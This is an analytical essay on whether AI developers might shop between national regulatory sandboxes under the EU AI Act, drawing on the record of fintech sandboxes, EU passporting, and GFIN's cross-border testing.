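# Sandbox shopping under the EU AI Act: what fintech's record predicts for general-purpose AI

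## Regulatory sandboxes, passports and the conditions for shopping between regulators

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets selected firms test an innovative product for a limited time under its supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016, for financial technology (fintech), and regulators in many other countries copied it. The European Union's AI Act has since extended the idea to artificial intelligence, and requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027.

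Because the sandboxes are national, a developer could apply to whichever is the most lenient, a practice known as sandbox shopping. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, warned that AI companies might do this deliberately, since some national authorities will have more staff and money than others. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, predicted that they will. Neither could point to an AI developer that had done so. When Ahern surveyed the member states in June 2025, only Spain had an AI sandbox running, and her argument relies on what happened in finance and in data protection. The warning is therefore a forecast by analogy, and its credibility depends on whether AI sandboxes share the features that make shopping worthwhile in finance, above all for companies that make large language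 models, whose products reach every member state at once.

### What a firm gets from a sandbox

Ahern traces the idea of a regulatory sandbox to Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials. Researchers test a new medicine on a small number of closely monitored patients before it goes on general sale, and firms could test a new financial product on a few customers in the same way.

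The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a manual for regulators, describes the usual sandbox process. A firm applies and shows that its product is new, that consumers would benefit from it, and that an existing rule hinders it. It submits a test plan with objectives, measures of success and a strategy for limiting risk. The regulator and firm then agree on how long the test will run, what data the firm will collect and how the test will end. Afterwards, the regulator evaluates the results and publishes what it learned.

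In between, the firm mostly receives advice. In Britain, according to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, each firm has a case manager. The firm can ask for an "informal steer" on how the rules might affect its product, which it follows at its own risk, or for individual guidance on its specific test. The FCA may also waive or modify one of its own rules if the rule is too difficult to meet in the test, but it cannot waive national or international law. If neither guidance nor a waiver is enough, the FCA can promise in writing to take no disciplinary action over the test. That promise lapses when the test ends and does not affect the firm's liability to customers.

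Regulators disagree about how far to relax rules in a sandbox. The OECD treats a temporary waiver or some flexibility as typical. Ahern found that the more traditional financial regulators refuse to relax any rules, others decide case by case, and some are opaque about their approach. The difference matters a lot to a firm comparing countries, because a waiver removes a rule for the length of the test, while good advice from a strict regulator only lowers the cost of complying with it.

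A place in a sandbox can also help a firm raise money. Ahern cites two studies that found a positive correlation between the opening of a sandbox and venture investment in fintech. The correlation is weak evidence of the sandbox's own effect, because a government that opens one is probably trying to attract fintech firms in other ways too. If investors do treat admission as a good sign, they may overestimate what it shows. Some critics call it "risk-washing" when a firm passes off a supervised trial as proof that its product is safe and lawful.

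### Tests, licences and passports

A licence, which financial regulators often call an authorisation, is a regulator's standing permission to carry on a regulated business with the public. The FCA's sandbox is "not regulatory exempt", so a firm must still obtain authorisation before it tests a regulated activity there. That authorisation covers only the agreed test, which normally involves few customers and lasts a short time. The firm needs wider permission to sell beyond those limits.

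A financial licence from one EU country may come with a passport, which is the right to serve the whole EU without a second licence. Suppose a payment company is licensed in country A and has customers in all the others. The regulator in A is the home authority, which granted the licence and has the main responsibility for supervising the company. The regulators in the other countries are host authorities. They have to accept A's licence, and they have narrower powers over the company.

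A fintech sandbox test carries no such right. When one country's regulator lets a firm try a product on two hundred local customers, no other regulator has to do anything about it. (AI sandboxes are a less settled case, since the AI Act foresees some mutual recognition of participation.)

Firms may exploit such differences through regulatory arbitrage or forum shopping. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that it falls under lighter rules or supervision while doing substantially the same thing. Forum shopping means choosing which authority will decide one's case in the hope of a more favourable decision. Lawyers first used the phrase for plaintiffs who picked their court. A firm can engage in arbitrage without choosing an authority, for instance by redesigning an account until it no longer meets the legal definition of a deposit. Forum shopping is possible even when every authority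 applies the same text, if some apply it more leniently. Sandbox shopping under the AI Act would be this kind of forum shopping, since one regulation binds all the member states.

### The AI Act, models and systems

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and covers any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever it is based. EU lawmakers amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI; the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list late technical standards and slow national preparations among the reasons. The Act treats models and systems separately. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products, as large language models can.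 An AI system is the working product, such as a chat assistant or a recruitment tool. Under Recital 97, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission describes AI agents as typically being systems with at least one general-purpose model inside. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, since 2026, many of the systems built on them, while national market surveillance authorities check most other systems on the market. The Act's definition of an AI sandbox mentions only systems, so a provider (the company that puts the AI on the market under its own name) would bring the chat assistant to a sandbox, with the model inside it. Ahern expects the main users to be providers of high-risk systems, meaning those in uses with the strictest product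 requirements, such as recruitment or medical devices.

### Five conditions for harmful shopping

A firm's choice of a lenient regulator weakens protection in other countries only if five conditions hold at once.

1. **Regulators differ in strictness.** The difference may lie in the written rules or only in how officials apply them.

2. **Firms may choose among them.** If the law ties a firm to the authority of the country where it has its head office, only firms that can move their head office have a choice.

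3. **Admission brings something valuable.** This could be market access, a waiver, free advice or a better hearing from investors.

4. **Other countries must accept the result.** Where they need not, a lenient decision stops at the border.

5. **Other countries cannot easily correct a lax decision.** A host authority may have to accept a foreign licence and still be able to halt a harmful practice within days. If the correction takes years, the firm keeps most of what it gained.

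The best measurement of the first condition comes from American banking. State and federal supervisors take turns examining banks chartered (licensed) by a US state, on a schedule fixed in advance. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of supervisor treated the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examination. Because the schedule determined who examined each bank, the gap cannot be due to weak banks choosing lenient supervisors.

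The same study illustrates why the first condition is not enough. Under rotation, the federal supervisor examines a bank on a fixed schedule, so the bank cannot avoid it in favour of a more lenient state supervisor. Marcelin and Ahern both expect national AI authorities to differ, but we can infer little about sandbox shopping from those differences until we know which firms may apply in which member states and what effect an approval has in the others.

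### When moving pays

Several of these conditions fit into one line of arithmetic. Moving to a more lenient country pays a firm if

S + r × M > c

Here S is what the firm saves during the test, or during the application if it wants a licence. M is what it would save on access to the wider EU market if every country accepted the lenient authority's approval, which is cheaper to obtain and keep. The share of countries that do accept it is r, between 0 and 1, and c is the cost of moving, which covers a local office, local staff, lawyers and lost time. S and M are both measured against staying at home, so a benefit that the home regulator also offers, such as free guidance of the same quality, adds to neither.

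In a hypothetical example, a firm would save €200,000 during the procedure (S) and €5 million on market access (M), and moving would cost it €1 million (c).

With a passported licence, every country has to accept the result, so r = 1:

€0.2 million + 1 × €5 million = €5.2 million, against a cost of €1 million

The firm comes out €4.2 million ahead. Even if the move cost four times as much, it would still pay.

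Now let the same firm seek a sandbox test, and suppose that only one of the other 26 member states gives the result any weight. Then r is 1/26, or about 0.04:

€0.2 million + 0.04 × €5 million = €0.4 million, against a cost of €1 million

The firm loses €0.6 million by moving. The regulator is as lenient as before and the prize is as large, but the firm can obtain hardly any of it. With these figures, the firm breaks even at r = 0.16, so acceptance by five of the 26 other countries would be enough to make moving worthwhile. A modest amount of mutual recognition could therefore draw firms to a sandbox that would otherwise attract none from abroad.

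The fifth condition also affects r. If host authorities can quickly shut out a passported firm, and authorities in nine out of ten countries would do so, r falls from 1 to 0.1 soon after the firm arrives. The left-hand side then falls to €0.7 million, and the move no longer pays.

The formula crudely counts all countries as equal, although acceptance by Germany is worth far more to most firms than acceptance by Malta. It also leaves out investors, who may value a sandbox place whether or not any foreign regulator recognises the test. If investors would pay €1 million more for a firm that had been through the foreign sandbox than for one that had been through the domestic one, the move in the second example would be profitable. Investors seem unlikely to pay that premium if the sandbox is known to be lax, since an easy pass gives them little information about the firm, but they might if they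 cannot tell a lax sandbox from a careful one.

The cost of moving also varies widely. For a start-up with ten employees, €1 million may be prohibitive. A multinational with offices in a dozen member states may face a c close to zero, so even a trivial saving during the test would be reason enough to apply abroad. Shopping would then occur even with r at 0, but it would do little damage elsewhere because no other country would have to accept the outcome. The inequality measures a firm's incentive to move, while the resulting harm depends mostly on the fourth and fifth conditions.

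### A race to laxity, or a safety valve

Economists and regulators have argued for decades about whether it is bad to let firms choose their regulator. American banks can choose between a state and a national charter, and the choice helps determine which federal agency supervises them. Two chairmen of the US Federal Reserve, twenty years apart, argued opposite sides of the question.

In *Maintaining the Soundness of Our Banking System*, Burns (1974) told American bankers that their regulatory system fostered "competition in laxity", in which agencies relaxed constraints or put off corrective measures and banks played them off against one another. He spoke in a year that had brought the two largest bank failures in the country's history up to then. An agency whose budget and standing depend on the banks it supervises has a reason not to drive them away, and once one agency becomes more lenient,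 the others come under pressure to follow.

Greenspan (1994), testifying in the Senate against a plan to merge the federal bank regulators into one, saw the same pressure as beneficial. He argued that banking statutes are general and leave the agencies a great deal of discretion, so banks need a "safety valve" against arbitrary or rigid treatment. Regulators take the blame when a bank fails but get no credit for loans that help a business grow, so he expected a regulator without rivals to become too cautious. He granted that banks seldom switched regulators and that switching was not easy, but he thought the possibility alone kept regulators reasonable. He was not a neutral witness, since the merger would have taken away most of the Federal Reserve's supervisory powers.

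Both men think that a regulator who fears losing firms will treat them more gently. Burns even allowed that this had perhaps been useful for a time, when it loosened overcautious restrictions left over from the Great Depression. They disagree about whether regulators would be too strict or too soft without that pressure, and the answer can differ between periods and industries. Competition could help an authority that takes two years to answer a simple question, but not one that already approves firms with little scrutiny.

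Later research on American banks supports both sides. Rezende (2014) studied banks that switched charters, using the fees that chartering authorities charge to separate the effect of switching from a bank's other circumstances. Banks received better ratings after they switched, but they also failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, as one would expect if regulators rated newcomers too generously. Rosen (2002), in *Is three a crowd?*, found that regulators seem to specialise, and that a bank changing its strategy can improve its performance by moving to a regulator better suited to it. He also found some evidence that switching lets banks escape examiners who merely want to avoid trouble. Both studies can be right, since banks switch for different reasons. Rezende's result should be applied to sandboxes with care, though, because a new charter changes who supervises a bank's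 whole business for years. It therefore resembles a passported licence much more than a six-month test.

### Why choice alone does not prove arbitrage

Firms have many legitimate reasons to prefer one regulator to another. Since the 2008 financial crisis, most American banks that changed charter have been small ones moving from national to state supervision. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor quoted by the Richmond Fed, attributed this to closer proximity and more customised treatment, since a small bank is more likely to get a state regulator on the phone. Customised treatment could also mean lenient treatment, and Agarwal and colleagues did find state supervisors more lenient. Because a bank might switch to a state charter either for more responsive supervision or to have its bad loans overlooked, the number of charter changes doesn't show which motive was more common.

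The same ambiguity will apply to AI sandboxes. Ahern lists what makes one sandbox more attractive than another: the entry criteria, the speed of decisions, the flexibility on offer, and the authority's expertise and funding. Only some of these concern leniency. A medical software company might go abroad because the authority there employs people who understand medical devices, and a start-up might stay at home because its staff and paperwork are in the local language. Speed is the hardest to interpret, because a quick decision may come from a well-staffed authority or from one that barely reviewed the application.

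Calling a firm's choice of regulator arbitrage therefore requires evidence beyond the choice itself. Useful evidence includes whether the firm had customers or staff in the country before it applied, whether a stricter authority had already rejected it, and whether the chosen authority required less of it than others required of similar firms. How firms respond when a lenient authority becomes stricter is even stronger evidence, because those that came for the expertise or the language have little reason to leave.

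## Fintech sandboxes in Britain and the European Union

The FCA wanted a sandbox partly to keep fintech firms in Britain. Its 2015 feasibility study for the Treasury cited an estimate that half of Europe's promising "disruptive" fintech start-ups were in the UK, and argued that Britain had to remain an attractive market to stay the leading centre. The FCA also expected a sandbox to save firms money. It wrote that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third and cut a company's valuation by about 15 percent, although the first figure came from research on medical technology and the second from research on biopharmaceuticals.

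A regulator with those aims competes for firms, much as American bank regulators did in Burns's account. It can compete by giving firms better advice or by demanding less of them, and following a firm through the procedure is the best way to tell which it is doing.

### From application to exit

The sandbox opened for applications in mid-2016. At first, firms had to apply in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year, but they can now apply at any time. An applicant fills in an online form describing its product, how it meets the entry criteria and how it would run the test. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a first review takes two to three weeks. A firm that fails this review gets no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. Firms that pass go before a panel of senior FCA staff, which aims to decide within 8 to 12 weeks.

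The FCA's sandbox has five eligibility criteria: the product must be intended for the UK financial market, be genuinely new and benefit consumers, and the firm must need the sandbox and be ready to test. The first criterion limits sandbox shopping, because a company with no plans to sell in Britain cannot get in just to have a British test on its record. The need criterion works against large firms, which could most easily afford to apply abroad. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* lists a dedicated supervisor who could answer the firm's question and significant in-house compliance resources among the signs that a firm does not need the sandbox. Some large firms have taken part anyway, including an established bank that tested a savings app with a small technology company.

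An accepted firm has about four weeks to prepare the test with its case officer and to request the regulatory tool it needs. For most start-ups, that tool is a licence limited to the test, which the FCA calls a restricted authorisation. The sandbox is free, but the firm applies for the licence separately and pays the same fee as for a full one. It still saves money because the requirements it has to meet are proportionate to the test.

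Waivers are harder to get because the FCA can grant one only if complying with the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. Under the 2015 plan, payment companies could not get waivers because separate legislation governed them.

The test usually lasts about six months, and the FCA sometimes requires more than the ordinary rules do. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95 percent of the market value, interest-free. The FCA made it hold capital above the regulatory minimum to cover those loans. The FCA also required many of the firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. In several tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser had to check the algorithm's recommendations.

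When the test is over, the firm has three months to submit a final report. To carry on, it must apply to have the restrictions lifted and meet the full licensing requirements. Otherwise, it winds the test down under an exit plan, which the FCA requires from every participant. One firm in the first year used its plan because too few customers signed up.

The FCA does not accept sandbox tests that involve taking deposits, underwriting insurance or running certain trading venues. In the first year, several would-be insurers could not meet the initial requirements. They could instead act as intermediaries and find an established insurer to underwrite the product.

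Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reported on a survey by the consultancy Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance, in which most firms found the authorisation process daunting. One sandbox participant, writing on Finextra, recalled having to learn the FCA's handbook and then complete the traditional authorisation forms. The British sandbox therefore competed mainly on advice and proportionate requirements, and offered little to firms that wanted to escape the rules.

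### Investment, competition and cost

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) shows good first-year results for the firms admitted to the sandbox. Of the 146 firms that applied to the first two cohorts, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those tested a product. Three quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their test, and around 90 percent of those were moving towards a wider launch. At least 40 percent of the firms that completed a test received investment during or after it.

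The FCA gave no comparable investment figure for the firms it rejected. It expects applicants to have built a version of the product and raised the money for the test before applying, so many of the firms it accepted might have found investors without its help. Participants told Deloitte (2018), in interviews for the same survey, that admission made them more credible to investors and customers, although the FCA insists that it does not pick winners.

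The positive correlation that Ahern reports comes from two academic studies. Cornelli and three co-authors examined the capital raised by firms in the British sandbox, and Goo and Heo examined venture investment in fintech. Neither provides much evidence about how firms choose between countries. If venture investment in a country rises after its regulator opens a sandbox, local start-ups may have raised more money, foreign start-ups may have moved in, or investors may have turned away from a neighbouring country. The national total would look the same in each case. Comparing firms inside and outside the British sandbox avoids this problem, but every firm admitted had already chosen Britain, so the comparison does not show where else it could have gone.

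A study of sandbox shopping would need different data, on where each firm was based before it entered the sandbox, which other sandboxes it had applied to, and what each of those would have required.

The World Bank's 2020 review, as Ahern summarises it, was less favourable to sandboxes. Policymakers gave mixed reports on whether sandboxes had increased competition. The review also found that sandboxes use a lot of staff time to help a few firms. Innovation hubs, where firms can put questions to the regulator without running a test, may help far more small firms, and sooner.

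The cost of supervision also limits sandbox shopping. An authority that assigns a case officer to every participant cannot accept many more foreign applicants unless it hires more staff or supervises each firm less closely. An authority under political pressure to report many participants might supervise less closely, but a small, careful sandbox would turn away most of the newcomers, as the FCA did with about two thirds of its first applicants.

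### Taking a test across the border

While Britain belonged to the EU, a British licence could let a firm operate in other member states, a right known as passporting. Depending on its terms, a licence obtained through the sandbox might therefore have given a firm access to those markets as well as a six-month test.

Under British rules from that period, in the PRA Rulebook, a firm from another country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) could passport only the activities that its home authorisation included. The Rulebook also shows that when certain British fund managers went abroad, the FCA had to send the host regulator a description of what their authorisation covered, with details of any restrictions. A firm therefore could not use a passport to escape the limits of a test licence. If the FCA had limited a firm to a few hundred British customers,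 the firm could not sell in France until the FCA lifted the restriction.

The FCA also had little power to make a passport easier to get. Passports cover activities regulated by EU law, and the FCA could not waive EU requirements, such as minimum capital for certain kinds of firm. It had the most freedom over purely national rules, which mattered less to other countries.

EU law leaves little room for partial licences. Huertas's *In principle authorisation and early activity regimes* describes the main EU frameworks for banks and investment firms as all or nothing, meaning a firm must have full authorisation or stay out of the business. Huertas thinks firms have a reason to engage in arbitrage because licensing is slow and unpredictable, and varies between member states despite their common rules. This criticism concerns the ordinary licence, which firms need whether or not they enter a sandbox.

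No other country has to recognise a sandbox test, but a sandbox can lead to a licence with effects abroad. In February 2022 Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, granted the first licence within its sandbox, to an investment firm called Assetera. The licence covers investment advice and portfolio management, which are services under EU investment law, so it is of a type that can support a passport to operate in other member states. A lax sandbox could therefore do harm abroad if an authority grew too fond of a firm it had coached for months and licensed it too readily, because the other member states would have to accept the licence.

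### Nineteen sandboxes and no common framework

The British model spread quickly. Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, cites a World Bank count of 73 sandboxes, open or announced, in 57 jurisdictions by November 2020. Five EU member states had one in January 2019, when Britain was still a member, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish joint report on regulatory sandboxes and innovation hubs* (2019). By 2024 Ahern knew of fintech sandboxes in 19 of the 27 remaining members. Many have no basis in statute, and some have no transparent operating rules, which leaves regulators much discretion. The EU never adopted a common framework for them.

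The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are three EU bodies that work towards consistent supervision of banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. In a joint report in January 2019, they expected national regulators to take different approaches to the same innovation, which would make it harder for firms to expand across the EU and create a risk of arbitrage (summarised in A&O Shearman's *EU report on regulatory sandboxes and innovation*). The ESAs proposed best practices for running sandboxes, partly to prevent regulators from working on different bases (Morgan Lewis, 2019).

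According to National Law Review's *EU supervisors scrutinise fintech sandboxes and innovation hubs*, the ESAs thought the key obstacle was that member states had written EU directives into national law in different ways, rather than the sandboxes themselves. The same business could fall under different definitions in neighbouring countries, and so need a different licence in each. The ESAs added that neither guidance nor a network of regulators could effectively solve this.

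If member states differ more in licensing than in their sandboxes, and a licence from one state lets a firm operate across the EU, a firm looking for lenient treatment has more to gain by choosing where to get its licence than by choosing where to test. The payment companies that went to Lithuania did so for a licence.

### The EU's procedure for cross-border tests

The ESAs got their network in 2019, when the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators (EFIF) was established. It brings together the national financial authorities that run sandboxes and innovation hubs, and other interested authorities. A worldwide group of regulators, the Global Financial Innovation Network, was already trying out cross-border tests when the European Commission tasked EFIF with designing a procedure for the EU. The result was EFIF's *Procedural Framework for Innovation Facilitator Cross-Border Testing* (2021).

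A firm can make three types of request:

- **Several sandboxes.** The firm tests in at least two member states, at the same time or one after the other, and further authorities may observe.
- **One sandbox with observers.** The firm tests in one country while authorities from others follow the preparation, the test and the evaluation.
- **Shared findings.** The firm tests in one country, and authorities elsewhere receive the findings.

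In each case the firm must first apply to a national sandbox in the ordinary way. It then fills in a common form naming the other authorities it wants to involve, and an EU website notifies them. Each authority decides for itself whether to take part. The test follows the rules of the country that hosts it. Afterwards, the host may share its final report with the other authorities and report the main lessons to EFIF.

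The procedure is voluntary for the authorities at every stage. An observer has no say over whether the firm gets in, what limits apply to the test, or how the host judges the results. A firm that wants to test in two countries has to satisfy each one's criteria separately. Domestic confidentiality law may allow the host to share only general information. EFIF states that the procedure does not affect the existing rules on cross-border services, so a successful test gives the firm no new right to operate in an observer's country.

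The firm therefore gains a chance to persuade other regulators. A German regulator that has watched a Danish test from the start may raise fewer questions when the firm applies in Germany. In the previous section's inequality, this could increase r, the share of other countries that give weight to the result, even though no law requires them to. The increase would come mainly for careful sandboxes, because a regulator that watched a lax test would have no reason to trust it.

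EFIF repeats the ESAs' concern that different national approaches could lead to forum shopping, but the procedure is a weak defence against it. A firm that has picked a lenient sandbox can leave the common form blank. If it does file a request, other authorities learn of it from an anonymised monthly overview and may ask to observe, but the firm can refuse.

It is unclear whether any firm has used the procedure. EFIF planned to keep a database of requests and report to its members every month, even when there were no requests, so the authorities should know. But a firm could have used the procedure without the public knowing, because EFIF would publish a participant's name only if the firm wanted it to.

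### How far to relax the rules

Regulators who refuse to relax any rule in a sandbox risk making some tests impossible. A start-up then has to pay for a licence and meet its conditions before it can find out whether anyone wants the product. This can happen even when the regulator wants to help, as the insurers who could not get into the British sandbox show.

The FCA considered going much further in 2015. Parliament could have exempted sandbox firms from authorisation, or declared that a sandbox test does not count as doing business. The FCA saw that this would give firms the most flexibility, but that customers could lose access to the compensation fund and the ombudsman, and that some firms might use the exemption as cover for unlicensed business. EU law settled the matter, because it required many kinds of financial firm to have a licence regardless of what Parliament decided. By 2022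 the FCA was telling applicants that it would not offer them bespoke rules.

Other objections apply even where the law allows regulators to relax the rules. Ahern points to the tension between a financial regulator's usual job of limiting risk and its new one of promoting innovation. A waiver for one firm may also be unfair to its rivals outside the sandbox, who still bear the full cost of compliance.

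National sandboxes in the EU have less room to differ than their variety suggests. Under EFIF's definition, a supervisor may use the discretion the law already gives it but may not set aside requirements that come from EU law. PwC Legal's note on the ESAs' 2023 update of their report quotes nearly the same definition. A firm comparing EU sandboxes could therefore find differences only in national rules, the use of discretion and the quality of advice.

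Greater flexibility would have to come from the EU itself. Euromoney reported calls for a pan-European testing platform after Denmark followed the British model. Ringe and Ruof (2020) proposed a "guided sandbox", which member states would run with guidance from EU institutions. This would address concerns about inconsistent national practice while leaving the tests to authorities that know the local market.

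Its effect on shopping is less certain. Common guidance would narrow the differences in strictness that make shopping attractive. But if other countries gave more weight to an EU-backed test, firms would gain more from entering the most lenient national sandbox. Shopping would decline only if the guidance were tight enough to outweigh that added incentive. The EU has since created a scheme for a single technology instead. The DLT Pilot Regime covers financial markets that use distributed ledgers such as blockchains, and PwC Legal describes it as a pan-EU regulatory sandbox.

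### Did any firm move for a sandbox?

The FCA's figures for the sandbox's first year are the closest thing to evidence that firms moved to join one. Applications came from Canada, Singapore and the United States, among other countries, and the FCA classed some of the firms it admitted as international. But most participants were already based in Greater London, and the foreign applicants had another reason to come, since anyone who wants to sell a regulated financial product in Britain needs the FCA's permission with or without a sandbox.

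Neither the FCA's report nor EFIF's framework identifies a firm that moved countries to enter a sandbox. This is only weak evidence that none did, because the FCA recorded where its applicants were based but not whether they had tried other regulators first. EFIF was designing a procedure and had no reason to trace individual companies' histories.

The United States offers a harder test of whether leniency attracts firms, because American firms can choose among states without crossing a national border or learning another language. At least eleven states have opened sandboxes for fintech and other industries. Nabil, who works for a think tank and supports well-designed sandboxes, writes that state fintech sandboxes have struggled to attract participants, which suggests that leniency alone is not enough. Small local markets and poor design may be partly responsible. Another likely reason is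 that a state can relax only its own rules, so a firm that leaves the sandbox still faces federal law and the law of every other state where it wants to do business.

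## The Global Financial Innovation Network's cross-border tests, 2019–2021

National sandboxes, like those of American states, apply only within their own borders. In February 2018 the FCA proposed a "global sandbox" in which a firm could test one product in several countries. Some respondents asked for a passport that would let a firm licensed in one country use the test facilities of the others. Such a passport would have given firms a strong reason to seek out the most lenient country.

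By August 2018 ten other regulators had joined the FCA, including those of Singapore, Australia and Dubai. The twelfth founder was CGAP, which works on financial services for poor people. CGAP's *Global Financial Innovation Network* describes how the sandbox idea grew into a network of regulators that would also share experience and work on policy together. In a consultation paper under the new name, GFIN (2018) left the passport as a long-term project because legal systems differ and regulators would first have to bring their rules closer together. The founders also decided against a single set of entry criteria.

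Under their plan, a firm would name the countries where it wanted to test, and each regulator would judge the application by its own criteria. The regulators still interested would agree a test plan with the firm, supervise the test and discuss the findings. A good test might help the firm get a licence later, but the firm would still have to meet the ordinary requirements. A regulator's involvement would not count as an endorsement.

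### The pilot

The network launched formally in January 2019 with 29 member organisations. That month it opened a pilot with 17 regulators and gave firms one month to apply. GFIN (2019) told firms to apply separately to every regulator under whom they wanted to test, and to meet each one's requirements independently, although Finextra wrote of "fast-track opportunities for authorisation implicit in the initiative".

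The regulators received 44 applications. Many came from cryptoasset businesses and from RegTech companies, which make software that helps financial firms comply with rules. Several of the RegTech companies used AI to check customers' identities or look for money laundering. In April 2019 the network chose eight firms to develop test plans: Onfido, Tradle, Ascent RegTech, Starling Trust, AlphaPoint, Coinvestion, DACX and Atlant. The FCA cautioned that selection did not guarantee a test, according to Finadium's *FCA announces GFIN cross-border testing pilot next steps*.

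None of the eight firms got a cross-border test. They spent six months working on joint plans with the regulators, but GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020), the network's report on the pilot, concluded that no firm had a plan that satisfied every country's criteria. Some of the products were still in development. The RegTech companies also needed a regulated financial firm as a partner to enter a domestic sandbox, and they struggled to find one outside their home markets.

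GFIN also noted a "noticeable lack of applications from large or international firms". It suggested that the one-month window may have been too short, or that the value of taking part may have been unclear. The second explanation seems more likely. A multinational could run parallel tests more easily than a start-up, but it probably already has licences in its main markets and can talk to those regulators without joining a pilot.

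### A simpler procedure for the first cohort

Applications for the first full cohort opened in October 2020, with 23 regulators taking part. Only two of them, the central banks of Lithuania and Hungary, were from the EU. The network had spent the intervening year making the procedure easier for firms, and this time it gave them nine weeks to apply.

The most visible change was a single application form. In the pilot, firms had filed four to six applications on average, and at least one had filed 14 (the network's later report gives the number as 17, which would have been every regulator in the pilot). With the new form, a firm selected the regulators it wanted and answered one set of questions, plus a few for particular countries. Australia's securities regulator also required its own form.

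The network also published a compendium listing the financial sectors each participating regulator covered and the help it could offer. During the pilot, some firms had applied to regulators with no authority over their kind of business, because nobody had collected this information in one place.

Each applicant also had a lead regulator, chosen from the authorities it had applied to. The lead regulator was the firm's single point of contact, relayed questions and kept the other authorities to the timetable. The firm filled in one joint test plan for all its countries, and the regulators discussed it together.

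A lead regulator had much less power than a home authority under the EU passport, because it only coordinated the other authorities, which still made their own decisions. The job was also burdensome. If a firm listed a dozen regulators, the lead had to get answers across as many legal systems and several time zones, while the pandemic ruled out meetings in person.

Of the 38 firms that applied, nine went on to plan a test and two ran one, according to GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022). The other seven (six by the report's count) withdrew or failed to agree a plan with their regulators. About one applicant in twenty tested a product, compared with more than one in four in the first two cohorts of the British sandbox, where a firm had to satisfy only the FCA.

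### Bedrock AI and BR-AG

The two live tests began in the second half of 2021. Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, had built a tool that reads companies' public disclosures and flags signs of misconduct or an approaching crisis. It tested a version for the Canadian market with the securities regulators of Alberta, British Columbia, Quebec and Ontario, which took the lead, so the test crossed provincial borders but no national one.

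The regulators tried the tool on sample disclosure documents. They reported that it did in seconds what would take an expert forensic analyst several hours, and that the warning signs it flagged probably indicated trouble. GFIN published no figures on how often the tool raised a false alarm or missed a real problem, so its accuracy is hard to judge. The regulators admitted that they should have agreed on measures of success before the test started. When they discussed how to evaluate the tool, they found that it had to become SupTech, software for supervisors' own use. Bedrock AI went on to develop a version for the Ontario regulator. The company also won an Australian government grant and worked with Australia's securities regulator on a similar product.

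Business Reporting – Advisory Group (BR-AG), a Polish company, makes reporting software for regulators and financial institutions. It tested a platform called ATOME: Matter, which turns legal reporting requirements into standard data definitions and templates. The Bank of Lithuania led the test, and five other authorities admitted the platform to their sandboxes: the central banks of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and the regulators of Abu Dhabi's financial centre, Kazakhstan's Astana centre and Bermuda. BR-AG worked with the authorities to develop a trial template for sustainability reports, with versions for banks, investment firms and insurers. The template would let supervisors compare how firms manage climate risks.

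BR-AG came closer than any other firm in the two rounds to leaving home for a foreign sandbox. It had little choice, because GFIN (2020)'s application form did not list Poland's regulator. It also had no obvious reason to seek leniency. Its template helped supervisors collect data and did not handle consumers' money, so even a very lenient regulator would have had few protections to waive.

For most fintech firms, regulators are an obstacle to reaching the market, but for these two companies they were potential customers, and each additional regulator was a sales opportunity. The network's founders had also hoped to see naturally cross-border businesses such as international money transfers, where several countries' consumer protection and money-laundering rules apply at once, but no money transfer product reached a live test in either round.

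The makeup of the applicants also suggests that the network worked best for products that needed the least permission. RegTech companies were the largest group in the first cohort, which did not surprise GFIN because many participating countries let them operate without a licence.

### Why the requirements added up

GFIN illustrated the pilot's entry rule with a firm that wants to test in Britain, Australia and Hong Kong and has to meet the criteria of all three. The British and Australian requirements differed widely. GFIN described how Australia's securities regulator let eligible firms test certain services for up to 12 months without a licence. A firm could begin once it had notified the regulator, within limits on its customers and their exposure. In Britain, the same firm would have needed a restricted authorisation before serving anyone. Easier entry in Australia did not exempt it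 from meeting the FCA's criteria in full before testing in Britain, or Hong Kong's before testing there.

Suppose that meeting the entry criteria costs a firm €50,000 in country A, €100,000 in B and €200,000 in C. If A's approval were valid in all three, the firm would go to A and pay €50,000. Under the network's rule, it would pay from €200,000, if C's criteria included everything A and B require, to €350,000, if the three sets of criteria had nothing in common. A's leniency lowers the firm's costs only in A.

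The firm could leave out C, but then it would have no test in C. GFIN told applicants in its *Cross-Border Testing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020) that if only some of their chosen regulators accepted them, they could plan a test with that group. Two acceptances were enough to continue. A firm might therefore end up with the two most lenient regulators on its list, but it could not use their approval anywhere else, so r in the earlier inequality was close to zero.

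Foster explains in *Magnificent Seven* that a financial firm that wants to sell into another country normally has to meet that country's requirements as well as those at home, unless the host grants some form of relief. The EU passport is an unusually strong exception. The network left the normal requirements in place and said before the first cohort that the process would not be a harmonisation exercise.

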